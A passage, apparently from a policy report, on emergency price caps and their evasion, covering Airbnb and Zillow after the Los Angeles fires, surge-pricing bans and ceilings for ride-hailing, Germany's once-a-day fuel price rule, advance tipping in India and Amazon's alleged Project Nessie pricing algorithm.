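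Airbnb says hosts set the prices, but the city says Airbnb sets them when Smart Pricing is on. At a hearing in June 2026, Airbnb's lawyers argued that no case law requires the company to "police" prices that hosts set with an optional tool (Varona, 2026, *Airbnb Seeks Toss Of Calif.'s Wildfire Price-Gouging Suit*).

Judge Robert Broadbelt refused to dismiss the city's case against Airbnb. He ruled that even if hosts set the prices, the city had adequately alleged that Airbnb broke the law by advertising those prices and charging for the rentals (Stempel, 2026, *Airbnb Must Face LA Lawsuit Alleging Price Gouging During 2025 Wildfires*). Airbnb disputes the allegations and points out that the company, its chief executive and its affiliated charity gave nearly $30 million to the recovery, including free emergency housing for almost 24,000 people.

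The ruling left the case pending and did not decide whether Airbnb had broken the law. If the court's reasoning holds up, the city won't need to prove that software caused the increases, because an illegal price that a host typed in by hand would also count against Airbnb.

### Amazon removes offers

Five years earlier, Amazon had faced the same problem with masks and hand sanitiser. In March 2020, the company announced in *Price Gouging Has No Place in Our Stores* that it had removed well over half a million offers because of pandemic price gouging and suspended more than 3,900 seller accounts in its American store. No prosecutor's office could have handled half a million cases in a few weeks. But the figure counts only the offers Amazon removed, so it doesn't measure how many overpriced offers stayed up or how many of the removed ones were priced high for a legitimate reason.

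Amazon also sells goods in competition with the sellers it polices. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in *Prime Gouging* (2020) that Amazon had raised its own prices by as much as 1,000% on some essentials. Public Citizen picked out individual products, so this figure is an extreme rather than a typical increase. The allegation illustrates a weakness of leaving enforcement to a marketplace, which has less reason to investigate its own offers than those of other sellers.

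### One state's law and one national price

State officials pursued individual sellers. Kentucky's attorney general, Daniel Cameron, opened price-gouging investigations into merchants based in the state who sold through Amazon. He later said some third-party online sellers had marked up masks and hand sanitiser by nearly 2,000%, according to Law360's *Ky. Price-Gouging Probes Of Amazon Sellers May Resume*. The Online Merchants Guild, a trade association, sued to stop the investigations.

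The Guild's argument depended on how Amazon handles prices. Amazon required each seller to set one price for the whole country. Suppose that Kentucky's law limits a bottle of sanitiser to $11 and the seller could legally charge $15 elsewhere. The seller can't charge $11 in Kentucky and $15 in Ohio, so obeying Kentucky means charging $11 everywhere. If several states have limits, the lowest becomes the national price:

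p ≤ min(c₁, c₂, …, c₅₀),

where c is each state's limit.

The Guild claimed that this violated the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits states' power to interfere with interstate trade. One part of it, the extraterritoriality doctrine, bars a state from controlling sales that take place entirely outside its borders. A federal district court found that the Guild would probably win. It said sellers had to "treat Kentucky prices as a national ceiling, or exit the national marketplace" (quoted in WilmerHale, 2020). The court blocked the investigations into sales on Amazon while the case went on.

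The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed this in 2021. According to Justia's *Online Merchants Guild v. Cameron* (2021), Cameron sought to enforce the law only against Kentucky sellers, over sales to Kentucky customers. The appeals court accepted that the law might affect prices in other states, but held that "that effect is not the law's direct or inevitable result", as quoted by the law firm Proskauer. The effect came from Amazon's decision to require a single price. If Amazon allowed a separate price for Kentucky, the seller could charge $11 there and $15 in Ohio.

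The ruling lifted the block on the investigations and sent the case back to the lower court, without deciding whether any merchant had gouged anyone. The Supreme Court later weakened the extraterritoriality argument further by rejecting a broad rule against state laws that affect prices elsewhere, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

The Sixth Circuit's reasoning is persuasive as constitutional law, because otherwise a marketplace could exempt its sellers from every state's law by adopting a national price. It was less helpful to the sellers, whom Kentucky was investigating over a price that Amazon's rule required to be the same nationwide. Only Amazon could change that rule, and Paul Rafelson, the Guild's chairman, objected that the sellers had little or no ability to make it do so. Bloomberg Opinion called the court's answers plausible but "ill-suited to the internet age".

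A seller could still comply by charging $11 everywhere. It would lose revenue but break no law, so the argument that compliance was impossible is too strong. That argument would be more convincing for a seller whose costs had risen above $11, but many price-gouging laws, including California's, make some allowance for higher costs.

### Sellers with a reputation to lose

Some sellers limited their price increases without being investigated. In *Seller Reputation and Price Gouging* (2021), Luís Cabral and Lei Xu studied the prices of 3M masks on Amazon. They reasoned that a seller who expects to be in business for years risks more by angering customers than one who has just arrived to profit from a shortage. To test this, they compared established sellers with those that entered the market after the pandemic began, measuring each price as a multiple of Amazon's own 2019 price.

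From mid-January to mid-March 2020, the masks sold for an average of about 2.72 times the 2019 price. When they were scarcest, newcomers charged roughly twice as much as established sellers, a difference of about 1.6 times the 2019 price. These figures imply that a mask that cost $1 in 2019 sold for around $1.60 from established sellers and $3.20 from newcomers. Cabral and Xu found similar results for Purell hand sanitiser, and when they used a seller's number of customer reviews to measure how much reputation it had to lose.

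Reputation may not explain the whole difference. Established sellers may have bought their stock cheaply before the pandemic, while newcomers may have bought theirs after prices had risen. The result for customer reviews makes reputation a more plausible cause, but a seller with many reviews probably also had better suppliers.

Even the established sellers charged far more than a 10% limit would allow. If reputation did restrain them, it was useful alongside a cap but too weak to replace one. Reputation has the least effect on sellers who arrive during an emergency and plan to leave afterwards, and officials also find these sellers hard to catch. Someone who sells 200 masks from a garage has no brand to protect and may have closed the account before anyone investigates.

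The same reasoning may help explain why Airbnb and Zillow acted quickly in Los Angeles. Both needed customers and regulators to trust them after the fires, while an owner renting out a spare house just once did not.

### Should the platform or the seller answer?

Lawyers disagreed about how far California's existing law applies to listing sites. Benjamin Reznik told Botros that it covers everyone involved in renting out a home and that the sites have a duty to monitor what people post. Timothy Reimers thought it would be a stretch to pursue the sites, though they could be liable if they knowingly posted illegal prices. Bonta took the broader view, warning companies, "Algorithm or not, you're still responsible for price gouging on your platforms."

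A platform is better placed than a seller or a prosecutor to enforce a simple percentage cap. It has the earlier prices of existing listings and can apply one rule to all of them at once, as Airbnb did. But it can't easily tell whether a landlord spent $20,000 on repairs or what a merchant paid for a box of masks. A platform liable for every mistake might remove any doubtful listing, including homes that people needed.

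In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 36, which would have required housing platforms to remove a listing if law enforcement told them its price was illegal, according to CalMatters. Newsom vetoed the bill over a different provision, which would have let legislators end extensions of the emergency limits, according to his message in the California Senate's *Governor’s Vetoes* (2025). The bill he signed in 2026 changed the rules for landlords but did not revive the removal duty.

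SB 36 would have made removals faster, but only after an official had noticed the listing. Noticing listings was the slow step in Los Angeles, where the city investigated about 1,100 referrals in most of a year while volunteers found 1,343 suspicious listings in 12 days. A better rule would require a platform to block increases above the cap automatically whenever its own records contain the earlier price, and to let a seller who claims higher costs submit evidence. The platform would be responsible for failing to apply the block and for any price its own tool set, and the seller for false evidence and for charging more outside the platform.

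This would have stopped most of the 442 increases that volunteers found on Zillow, if the site's records were accurate. It would have done less about the 901 new listings, because checking those requires reliable information about each home's size and whether its owner had rented it out in the past year. It would also have missed the landlord who asked for $11,000 over the phone, so officials would still have needed a complaint from the tenant.

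## Do limits written in advance work better?

California already had its 10% rule when the Los Angeles fires started, and landlords broke it anyway. But officials there didn't have to devise a limit during the emergency, as India's ministry did when airfares soared. Writing a limit in advance settles the baseline and the level of the cap before people are angry about prices, but whoever writes it has to guess what the next emergency will be like.

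### Clauses that start with a declaration

Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2*, a ride-hailing company "shall not raise base fares" during a state of emergency declared by the governor or the federal government. Governor Charlie Baker signed the ban in summer 2016, after complaints about surge prices in blizzards, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Baker seeks to lift ban on surge pricing during COVID emergency* (2020). The ban takes effect when the emergency is declared, and nobody has to calculate a ceiling.

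The term "base fares" is ambiguous. A company could argue that the base fare is whatever the multiplier applies to, so a $20 trip at 3x still has a base fare of $20. Baker tried to fix this with a bill that explicitly named surge pricing and would have let the regulator approve exceptions (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 2019). The legislature didn't take it up.

In its *Order Opening Rulemaking* (2026), the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities, which regulates ride-hailing, reads the law as a ban on surge. Its draft rules, *Transportation Network Company Oversight*, would define base fares as the booking, time and distance charges, and forbid raising them in an emergency "including through Surge Pricing". But the draft puts waiting fees, cancellation fees and "other surcharges" in a separate category that the emergency ban doesn't cover. A company could hold its base fares steady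 and add a surcharge, limited only by a vaguer ban on "excessive" rates.

The draft would make the ban much easier to check. Companies would report the surge charge on every ride, and the department could audit their code and algorithms. The reports would arrive monthly and cover the month before last, so on 1 March the department would receive the data for January. The department could use the data to punish companies that overcharged during a snowstorm, but would receive it too late to stop them.

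The District of Columbia limits surge pricing in an emergency instead of banning it. Once the mayor declares a state of emergency, a company's multiplier can't exceed "the next highest multiple below the 3 highest multiples", according to the D.C. Council's *Dispatch services*. This is the 60-day formula from Uber's New York agreement, but it applies to every company and doesn't expire after three years.

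As in New York, ordinary peaks raise the District's emergency ceiling. The law counts peaks across the whole metropolitan area, so a few busy nights in the Virginia suburbs can raise the ceiling downtown. Uber's policy excluded emergency days from the calculation, but the District's law doesn't. A company must tell customers its rates before they book, but this section of the law doesn't require it to publish the emergency ceiling, so riders have nothing to compare the rates with.

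Western Australia has the strictest wording of the three. Regulations under its *Transport (Road Passenger Services) Act 2018* forbid any fare "calculated by reference to an element of surge pricing" in an area under an emergency declaration. They also forbid charging people extra to be picked up ahead of others. Officials can demand to see how a company calculates its fares, and a company that breaks the ban faces a fine of A$30,000.

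### An emergency that lasted more than a year

These bans were written for storms and fires. In March 2020, Massachusetts and Western Australia declared Covid-19 emergencies, and both bans took effect statewide and indefinitely. The WA Department of Transport's *COVID-19 information for passenger transport industry* explains that the ban was meant to protect people leaving a dangerous area from high fares, and that nobody had envisaged a long statewide emergency when it was written.

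Western Australia amended its regulations in 2020 so that the head of the transport department could exempt an area from the ban during a particular emergency. The department then exempted the whole state for the Covid-19 declaration, but a flood or bush fire would still have triggered the ban.

Massachusetts needed a new law to do the same. By autumn 2020, the House had passed a provision to lift the ban, but the Senate had not acted, and Baker was trying again through a budget bill. Uber said that waits in Boston, which had been similar to those in New York and Philadelphia before the pandemic, were now nine minutes longer on average. Uber wanted the ban lifted, and the pandemic may have affected drivers differently in each city, but the gap is large enough that the ban probably explains some of it. Surge pricing returned on 15 June 2021, about 15 months after the emergency began (NBC Boston,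 *Surge Pricing Returns to Rideshares in Mass*, 2021).

Both states had banned surge pricing completely, but they differed in who could suspend the ban. Western Australia gave that power to one official, which carries a risk because a company can lobby one official more easily than a legislature. The regulations reduce that risk by requiring the official to publish each exemption in writing and tie it to a named emergency.

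A short disruption may be over before any official has signed the emergency declaration that triggers a price cap. When a computer fault stopped every train in Melbourne during the evening peak on 13 July 2017, Uber's prices reached nearly four times the normal level, according to Information Age's *Victoria moves to cap Uber surge pricing*. Officials are also unlikely to declare a state of emergency over a signalling computer fault.

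In 2023, New South Wales reached an agreement with Uber to limit surge pricing when something goes wrong on the transport network. The NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement* describes a direct line between Uber's regional security centre and the state's Transport Management Centre, so that Uber can apply the limit immediately. The Daily Aus' *Uber will limit surge pricing in NSW* puts the limit at double the normal fare. SBS reported that some surge remains to attract drivers to the affected area.

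This is probably the best of the four triggers for a train failure, because the people running the trains know about it first. But the agreement covers only Uber, whereas Western Australia's ban covers every booking service in the state.

### Permanent ceilings in India and the Philippines

A fare ceiling that always applies needs no trigger. India's road transport ministry set one in its 2020 guidelines, which limited ride-hailing fares to 1.5 times the base fare. In July 2025 it raised the limit to twice the base fare, as Gandhi reported in *Govt permits surge fares of up to 2x base rate*. There is also a floor of half the base fare, and the ministry gave the states three months to adopt the new guidelines, according to Deccan Chronicle's *New Cab Aggregator Rules Allow Fares Up to 2x During Peak Hours*.

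Not all states agree with the ministry. Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Govt Issues Draft Rules to Regulate Ride-Hailing Platforms* reports that Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, proposed to keep the ceiling at 1.5 times the base rate set by its transport authority and to limit discounts to 25% below that rate. The same app could face different ceilings in different states. But where a public authority sets the base rate, passengers can calculate the maximum fare without the company's data.

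The main advantage of a permanent ceiling is that it covers the first hour of an emergency, when nobody has declared one yet and the company may not know what has happened. In Sydney, where fares rose to four times the normal price, a 2x limit would have held them to double from the first minute.

The main drawback of a ceiling set in advance appears on ordinary busy evenings. In the invented market from the start of this report, the busy evening clears at 1.67x with 73 rides. A ceiling of 1.5x brings 70 drivers for 80 requests, so three fewer people travel and ten requests go unanswered. A ceiling of 2x has no effect that evening because the price never reaches it. In the emergency, the two ceilings allow almost the same number of rides, 47 and 50, but riders pay a third more under the higher one. India's change in 2025 therefore makes sense for rush hour, but it gives up some protection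 in a disaster. The same ceiling has to cover both situations, and it doesn't apply to extras such as tips requested before a ride.

In the Philippines, the limit was poorly defined. A 2019 rule capped surge at twice the base fare, according to PhilSTAR Life's *LTFRB enforces temporary surge price limit on ride-hailing services* (2025). This could mean that the whole trip could cost up to twice the base fare, or that the surge alone could, which would bring the total to three times the base fare. The Philippine Star's *LTFRB orders lower TNVS surge pricing* (2025) reported that the Land Transportation Franchising and Regulatory Board (LTFRB), which had issued the rule, later acknowledged that the rule lacked clear parameters for computing fares and had led to many complaints.

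For the 2025 Christmas season, the board issued a tighter and clearer limit. The surge could not exceed the sum of a trip's distance and time charges, according to the Inquirer's *LTFRB issues circular imposing cut in surge pricing for TNVS* (2025). If those charges came to 150 pesos, the surge could add at most another 150. GMA News (2025) reported that Grab, the dominant ride-hailing company in the region, called this a 50% reduction. Grab had evidently been using the more generous reading of the old rule.

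The board also barred companies from taking any share of the surge, as Salcedo (2025) reported in *LTFRB imposes 19-day cap on TNVS surge pricing*. Like Uber's donations to the Red Cross, this removed the company's direct gain from a higher multiplier, but it was simpler because the money stayed with the driver.

The cap was due to run from 17 December to 4 January. Grab asked for more time to consult drivers and finish reprogramming its system, according to the Inquirer, and the board moved the start to 20 December (GMA News, 2025). Passengers lost three of the cap's 19 days, just before Christmas. A company can do this programming months ahead only if the rule already exists.

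Grab warned that the cap would shift costs onto drivers, who face heavier traffic and burn more fuel during the holidays. The board seems to have accepted part of this argument. Alongside the cap, it allowed a fixed pick-up fare, which pays the driver for driving to the passenger. In 2026 it brought this fare back "to prevent service shortages", according to the Inquirer (2026). For a sedan, the maximum pick-up fare is 26 pesos per kilometre, up to 130 pesos at five kilometres, and companies may not match riders with drivers more than five kilometres away.

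The pick-up fare is a sensible addition to a ceiling. Surge partly pays drivers to cross town for a passenger, and a charge per kilometre covers that cost without letting the fare rise simply because people are desperate. The charge is also easy to check, since both sides can see how far away the car was.

### Supervising Grab

Grab became dominant in South-East Asia partly by buying Uber's business there in 2018. The purchase removed its main rival, and competition authorities in Singapore and the Philippines tried to hold its prices near their earlier level.

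Singapore's competition commission found that fares, net of discounts, rose by 10% to 15% after the sale. In September 2018 it fined the two companies a total of S$13 million and ordered Grab to keep its earlier pricing algorithm and driver commissions. This order is clear and places little burden on the company in ordinary times, because it had already been operating that way. But a company can keep its algorithm and still change its prices by withdrawing discounts or by changing the software's inputs, as the airline analysts did when they inflated their demand forecasts.

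The Philippine Competition Commission capped Grab's average fares and appointed an outside monitor to compare them with the agreed level each quarter. In January 2019 it fined Grab 6.5 million pesos for giving the monitor deficient and inconsistent data. That November it announced another 23.45 million pesos in fines for breaches of the commitments. About 5 million of that was to go back to riders.

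New York's and India's emergency caps were not checked nearly this closely. The first fine also shows that a monitor who depends on the company for data can measure only what the company hands over. The process took months, which was acceptable for a slow rise in fares after a merger but would do little to help riders during a storm.

An average would also be the wrong measure for emergencies. Suppose a company's average fare may rise by up to 20%. If 95 trips out of 100 cost the normal fare and five cost four times as much during a flood, the average rises by only 15% and the company has complied. The Philippine cap limited Grab's market power over its riders as a whole, but gave much less protection to any one rider during an emergency.

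### One price rise a day

Austria limits how often petrol stations can raise their prices, but not how high the prices can go. The once-a-day limit dates from 2009, according to tuenews (2026). Under the version that Germany copied in 2026, a station may raise prices only at noon but may cut them at any time.

Germany acted after war in the Middle East pushed up the price of E10 petrol by almost 28 cents a litre and diesel by 51 cents between the end of February and 25 March. Parliament passed the rule within two weeks as part of a larger package, and Rengier and Preetz (2026) complain in *Tackling High Fuel Prices* that this left lawyers little time to evaluate it. The rule took effect on 1 April. In *Fuel Markets in Crisis*, written just before the vote, Jeromin (2026) called the scheme the "(former) Austrian model", which suggests that Austria had already changed its own version.

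The rule was meant to make prices easier to follow and to prevent short spikes. German stations had been changing prices more than 20 times a day, in seven or eight cycles of a sharp rise followed by gradual cuts. Drivers had little chance of guessing when prices would next be low.

The rule also makes price cuts riskier for stations. Before April, a station that dropped its price by two cents to win customers could raise it again an hour later. Now it has to keep the lower price until the next noon, even if wholesale prices jump in the meantime. The safe choice is therefore to set a high price at noon and lower it slowly. ADAC, Germany's large motoring club, warned before the rule took effect that stations would cut prices less often, according to Mobility Energy's *'Pumpers' profit margin increased'* (2026). ADAC later concluded that oil companies were building a risk surcharge into the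 noon increase, heise online's *ADAC* (2026) reported.

Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins*, with price data from about 15,000 stations for the two weeks on either side of 1 April. They measured each station's margin, the pump price without taxes and fees minus the wholesale price in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp. They looked for a jump on the day the rule began, after allowing for existing trends, weekdays and the Easter holidays. The margin on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. With value-added tax, that is about €3 to €3.50 on a 50-litre tank.

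For diesel, they estimated an increase of 2 to 3 cents, with a margin of error so wide that the true effect could be zero or as large as the one for petrol. *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* used a different statistical method and found similar effects, an increase of nearly 5 cents for petrol and no discernible effect on diesel.

The rule took effect across Germany on the same day, so Jung and colleagues had no unaffected stations for comparison, and a war was disrupting the oil market at the time. The effect they found was strongest at the start and then faded, so 5 to 6 cents may overstate the lasting increase. Still, two methods both indicate an increase, and stations had an understandable reason to charge more. The evidence is good enough to conclude that the rule didn't lower petrol prices in its first weeks and probably raised them.

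Germany might have anticipated this from the Austrian research, which Jung and colleagues describe as inconclusive on average prices, with one study showing that such a rule can backfire. Austria's system also publishes only the prices of the cheaper half of stations, so a station has to be cheap to appear. Germany left out this feature and publishes every price.

Whether drivers gain from the rule depends on whether they can choose when to fill up. Prices are now lowest in the late morning and highest just after noon. According to dpa's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules*, ADAC put the average gap between a day's highest and lowest price for E10 at a record 14.6 cents a litre. On a 50-litre tank, that is €7.30, more than twice the average increase that Jung and colleagues estimated. A retired person who fills up at eleven may well be better off than before. Someone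 who has to fill up on the way home from work or in the middle of a long drive is probably worse off.

The rule is better at making breaches clear than at controlling prices. Nobody has to declare an emergency or establish a baseline, and anyone who sees a price rise at three in the afternoon knows the station has broken the rule. According to dpa's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026), the consumer service Mehr-Tanken used official price data to find that 2,995 of 15,240 stations had broken the rule by mid-May, with about 17,000 prohibited price increases. Fines can reach €100,000.

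Nearly one in five stations broke the rule, which is a high share for such a simple one. But the count is better evidence than anything available on India's airfare caps, where passengers had to rely on screenshots and a survey. Mehr-Tanken could count the violations because Germany has required petrol stations to report price changes almost immediately since 2013, 13 years before it had a limit to enforce.

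## How do firms, drivers and sellers get around a cap?

A German petrol station that raises its price at three in the afternoon breaks the rule openly. Evasion is harder to catch, because the price stays within the limit or nobody outside the company can tell whether it does. A company, its drivers or its sellers can change the baseline, the form of the charge, the availability of the service, or the timing of the price rise, and sometimes the software could make the change without anyone deciding to.

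Evidence of intent is scarce. Some of these practices are well documented, but most of them also have an ordinary business explanation.

### A normal price that riders can't see

Until 2016, Uber's app showed riders a lightning bolt and the surge multiplier before they ordered. That April the company began testing a single upfront fare, promoted with the words "No math, no surprises", in New York, Miami, several other American cities and five Indian ones. The only remaining sign of surge was a faint line about "increased demand" under the fare, according to Hawkins in *Uber is trying to make you forget that surge pricing exists*.

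Nothing suggests that Uber replaced the surge multiplier with upfront fares to escape its emergency caps. Most riders care more about what they will pay than about a multiplier, and Uber's carpooling service already used upfront fares. Surge was also unpopular all year round, so the company had good reason to make it less visible even without emergencies. But the change weakened outside checks as much as deliberate evasion would have, because riders now had to know what a trip normally cost to tell whether a fare exceeded the cap.

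Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* illustrates how hard that is to find out. In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports had volunteers price 30 routes in 17 states, half on Uber and half on Lyft. They generally checked each route within six minutes of one another, often within the same minute. On every route, the quotes fell into at least two groups that were 5% or more apart. The median gap between the lowest and highest groups was 42.4%.

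Consumer Reports originally put the gap at 49.8%. Uber matched the anonymised results to its own records, identified the volunteers and found three mistakes, including one by a person who had priced reserved trips instead of ordinary ones. Consumer Reports then corrected the figure.

Discounts caused much of the spread in prices in at least some places. At 5:47 p.m. in Phoenix, 18 volunteers saw Uber fares of about $55 to $60 before discounts, a difference of 9%. After discounts, the fares ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a difference of 38%. In Atlanta, 37 people priced the same Lyft ride in the same minute. Most saw a price of about $12.93 or $14.99 before discounts, but one discount cut the price to $2.28.

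The test did not control for the number of nearby drivers, the pickup time or each rider's exact location. Uber and Lyft both objected that the test itself could have looked like a rise in demand. Christo Wilson, a researcher on the 2015 study that used imitation copies of Uber's app, doubted that so few people could have had such a large effect. Both companies deny setting base fares according to who the rider is, and Consumer Reports does not dispute this. The test is good evidence that an outsider can't establish the normal fare by opening the app once, though it is weak evidence about why the prices differed.

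A cap set as a multiple of the normal fare can vary widely depending on which fare counts as normal. On an 18-mile Lyft trip across Kansas City, about half of the 55 volunteers saw a price of roughly $40, seven saw less than $31, and the highest quotes were around $65. If an emergency cap allows twice the normal fare, a $31 baseline would limit Lyft to $62, which is less than some volunteers were quoted with no emergency, while a $65 baseline would let it charge $130.

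Uber argues that its platform has no true baseline price, because conditions change nearly every second. Keith Chen, an economist who used to run Uber's economic research and helped create its surge algorithm, disagrees. He told Consumer Reports, "What you're seeing with your data is indeed a baseline." The fare quotes in that data support him on many routes. For a trip from Manhattan's Chinatown to Queens, 17 of 29 riders saw fares within two cents of each other.

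One Consumer Reports volunteer saw an Uber fare of $65.95 next to a crossed-out $82.08, with a banner saying that fares were lower than usual. Forty other riders on the same route saw almost exactly the same $65.95 fare. Consumer Reports classified 12.4% of advertised discounts as fake, including this one. Uber replied that the crossed-out figure was a historical comparison. If so, Uber can calculate the usual fare, which a cap requires.

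The choice of baseline would affect how much a company could charge. Under a rule like New York's, which makes increases of more than 10% suspect, a fare could reach $90.29 before becoming suspect if the baseline were $82.08, but only $72.55 if it were $65.95. A company might defend an emergency fare by citing an inflated crossed-out price. That is speculation, but a regulator would be unwise to take the baseline from the rider's screen. Company records are a better source, and Uber's ability to look up individual volunteers' quotes suggests that its records are detailed enough.

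### Tips before the ride

India caps ride-hailing fares at a multiple of a base fare, and some of what riders pay has moved outside the fare, into tips. In May 2025, Uber's Indian app let riders add a tip before a driver accepted the trip, with the explanation that "the driver may be more inclined to accept the ride". Riders could not change the tip later, according to Outlook Business' *After Uber, Ola and Rapido Face CCPA Investigation Over Advance Tipping*.

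An extra payment that helps a rider get a car works much like surge. Suppose the base fare is 200 rupees and the cap is twice that. At a busy time, the app charges the full 400 rupees and a rider adds a tip of 100. She pays 2.5 times the base fare, although the fare itself is within the cap.

Drivers received the whole tip, but the platform could gain from it too. Let k be what the platform earns on each completed ride, N the number of requests, and a(p + t) the share of requests that drivers accept when the fare is p and the tip is t. The platform earns

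k × N × a(p + t).

Once the fare reaches the cap, only the tip can rise. If the platform earns 40 rupees a ride and tips raise the share of requests drivers accept from 50% to 70%, its income from 100 requests goes from 2,000 to 2,800 rupees. That assumes the tips bring in extra drivers or persuade existing ones to take trips they would have refused. If every driver is already busy, tips only change which riders get a car.

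India's Central Consumer Protection Authority investigated Uber and its rivals Ola and Rapido over advance tips, which the consumer affairs minister, Pralhad Joshi, called "unethical and exploitative". Telangana Today reported in *Advance tipping still active on ride apps, ignoring govt notice* (2025) that the feature was still active more than a month after the authority sent notices.

A smaller app, Namma Yatri, removed its prompt, which had told riders "High Demand, adding a tip helps you find a ride faster". The company denied misleading anyone. In figures it gave to the authority, rides with extra payments had slower pickups and lower acceptance rates than ordinary rides, according to TaxGuru's *Namma Yatri Case* (2026). The figures don't support the promise of a faster ride, but they don't show that tips were useless either, since people are most likely to add one when no driver will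 take the trip. The authority closed the case after the company removed the feature.

In December 2025, India's Ministry of Road Transport and Highways issued its *Amendment in Clause 14 and 15 of Motor Vehicles Aggregators Guidelines, 2025*, which lets an app ask for a tip only after the journey and requires that the driver receive all of it. Eight months later, the ministry wrote to every ride-hailing company in the country because some apps were still showing prompts such as "Advance Tip" and "Choose an Add-on".

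In that letter, *Compliance with Clause 14.15 of the Motor Vehicle Aggregator Guidelines, 2025* (2026), the ministry interprets the rule broadly and tells companies to remove any message or payment option suggesting that extra money might bring a quicker ride, whatever they call it. Otherwise, a company could get around the rule by renaming the tip an add-on. The ministry asks for changes "without delay" but mentions no penalty.

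In a LocalCircles survey from November 2025, 78% of app-based taxi users said they had received repeated requests for tips, subscriptions or add-ons even after declining them, Outlook Business reported. Respondents chose whether to take part, as in LocalCircles' airfare survey, but the ministry's own list of prompts shows that the practice existed and continued after the rule.

The prompts' link to the fare ceiling is less certain. The consumer authority objected that they manipulated or misled riders, not that they pushed the price over a limit, and the reports don't show how often the fare had already reached its ceiling when a prompt appeared. A simpler rule would avoid this question by applying the ceiling to the total a rider agrees to pay before the trip ends. Massachusetts could do the same with the "other surcharges" that its draft emergency rules leave out.

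Other sellers have had similar opportunities to avoid a cap. Air India excluded itineraries with stops or mixed cabins from its own fare cap, though it gave a technical reason. The Los Angeles landlord who asked for nearly twice the advertised rent did so by phone, which required no software.

### Drivers who hold out for more

A fare ceiling limits what the app can charge, but a driver can refuse the trip and try to charge more in person. Telangana Today reported complaints from Indian passengers that drivers refused rides, asked for cash, or cancelled when they learned the destination. If the ceiling is twice the base fare, a rider willing to pay three times the base fare and a driver who wants that much can both gain from a cash deal. The payment does not appear in the company's data, so even a full audit of its algorithm would miss it.

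These complaints don't show how often the cap caused drivers to refuse trips. Drivers also refuse trips because the destination is inconvenient or the ride is short, and they did this long before India had any limit on surge pricing.

Drivers have also withheld rides together to push up the app's price. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) cites a television report that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, switched off their apps for a minute or two several times a night. The software detected a shortage and raised the fare, and the drivers switched back on to collect it. In online forums, London drivers urged each other to stay logged off until surge began, and a Los Angeles driver suggested holding up a sign at the airport telling others to wait for 2.5x. The forum posts suggest that drivers understood the method, but they are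 weaker evidence that drivers used it.

Yu and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when the tactic works. In the model, drivers and riders arrive in one area at steady rates. The platform sets its price based on the number of drivers online, ignoring those waiting offline, and can change the price only gradually. The drivers agree to all log off when the price falls below one threshold and all return when it rises to a higher one. The platform treats their return as a surplus of drivers, so it lowers the price until they log off again.

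Going offline together can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no driver does better by staying online alone. A driver who stays online while the others are offline gets a trip sooner but at a lower price, and may earn more by waiting.

The tactic can still leave drivers as a group worse off. Yu and colleagues prove that when enough drivers and riders use an area, every self-sustaining cycle of this kind lowers drivers' total gain. Some drivers collect high fares, but many others get their trips while the price is falling, and drivers spend more time waiting overall. Riders who get a car may pay less on average, but while the drivers are offline, even a rider willing to pay a great deal may not find one.

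They propose a minimum price as a remedy, which makes logging off less attractive because the fare can't fall as far. As a rule of thumb, they set the minimum at the price where twice as many riders would request a trip as in the most efficient steady state. If 50 people an hour request a trip at an efficient price of $20, and 100 would at $12, the minimum would be $12.

A cap on high fares has a mixed effect on log-offs. Drivers waiting for 2.5x under a 2x ceiling will wait for nothing, so the ceiling limits what they can gain. But they can still push the fare up to the ceiling on an evening when it would otherwise be lower. On the busy evening in the invented market, 40 + 20m drivers work and the price settles at 1.67x. If a third of them log off, the software counts only 26.7 + 13.3m drivers:

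140 − 40m = 26.7 + 13.3m, so m is about 2.13.

The fare stops at the 2x ceiling, so a regulator checking it would find nothing wrong. When the missing drivers return, 80 drivers compete for 60 requests. Those 60 rides at 2x bring in the equivalent of 120 normal fares, compared with about 122 for the 73 rides at 1.67x. The drivers who get a trip earn more, but drivers as a group earn slightly less and 13 fewer people travel.

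### Project Nessie and the quiet months

A company can also avoid scrutiny of a price rise by timing it for when people are less likely to be watching. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in a 2023 complaint that Amazon did this with an algorithm code-named Project Nessie. No emergency cap applied to Amazon's prices, so the alleged aim was to avoid public attention and investigation rather than a legal limit. The same tactic could help a company evade a cap, because officials often check prices only at certain times. India's aviation regulator, for example, checks 78 routes once a month.

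According to the FTC, Amazon had found that other shops' pricing software often copied its prices, even when they went up. Amazon's Nessie algorithm predicted which products' price increases competitors would match. Amazon raised those prices and kept them high if the competitor followed. If the competitor didn't, Amazon was more expensive for a while. The company allegedly considered this risk worthwhile if competitors followed at least 20% of the time. If that was the break-even point, a successful increase must have gained Amazon about four times what a failed one cost.

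The complaint cites Amazon's estimate that Nessie added more than $1 billion to its profits from 2016 to 2018. In April 2018, customers spent almost $194 million on more than 8 million items whose prices Nessie had set.

Amazon allegedly switched off its pricing tool, Nessie, for the Christmas shopping season and for Prime Day, its annual sale, because "of increased media focus and customer traffic". Fortune (2023) quotes the FTC's charge that Amazon turned Nessie back on "when it thinks that no one is watching". According to the agency, Amazon turned the tool on or off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. In January 2017, after one holiday pause, Amazon ran Nessie on twice as many products as before to recover the profit it had missed.

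Amazon could pause its pricing tool and then recover the lost profit by running it on twice as many products for as long as the pause lasted. Suppose the tool earns $10 million a month and its profit rises in proportion to the number of products. A two-month pause would cost Amazon $20 million, and doubling the number of products for the next two months would earn an extra $20 million. Amazon would make $40 million over the four months, the same as without the pause, but an investigator who checked prices only during the pause would find no effect.

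Amazon disputes the account of what Nessie was for. Its spokesman Tim Doyle said the tool was meant to stop price matching from making prices unsustainably low, and that Amazon scrapped it years ago because it didn't work as intended (Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents*). The FTC says the products were already selling at a profit and that a senior executive asked in January 2022 about turning on "our old friend Nessie". Amazon's cost and price records should show which account fits better.

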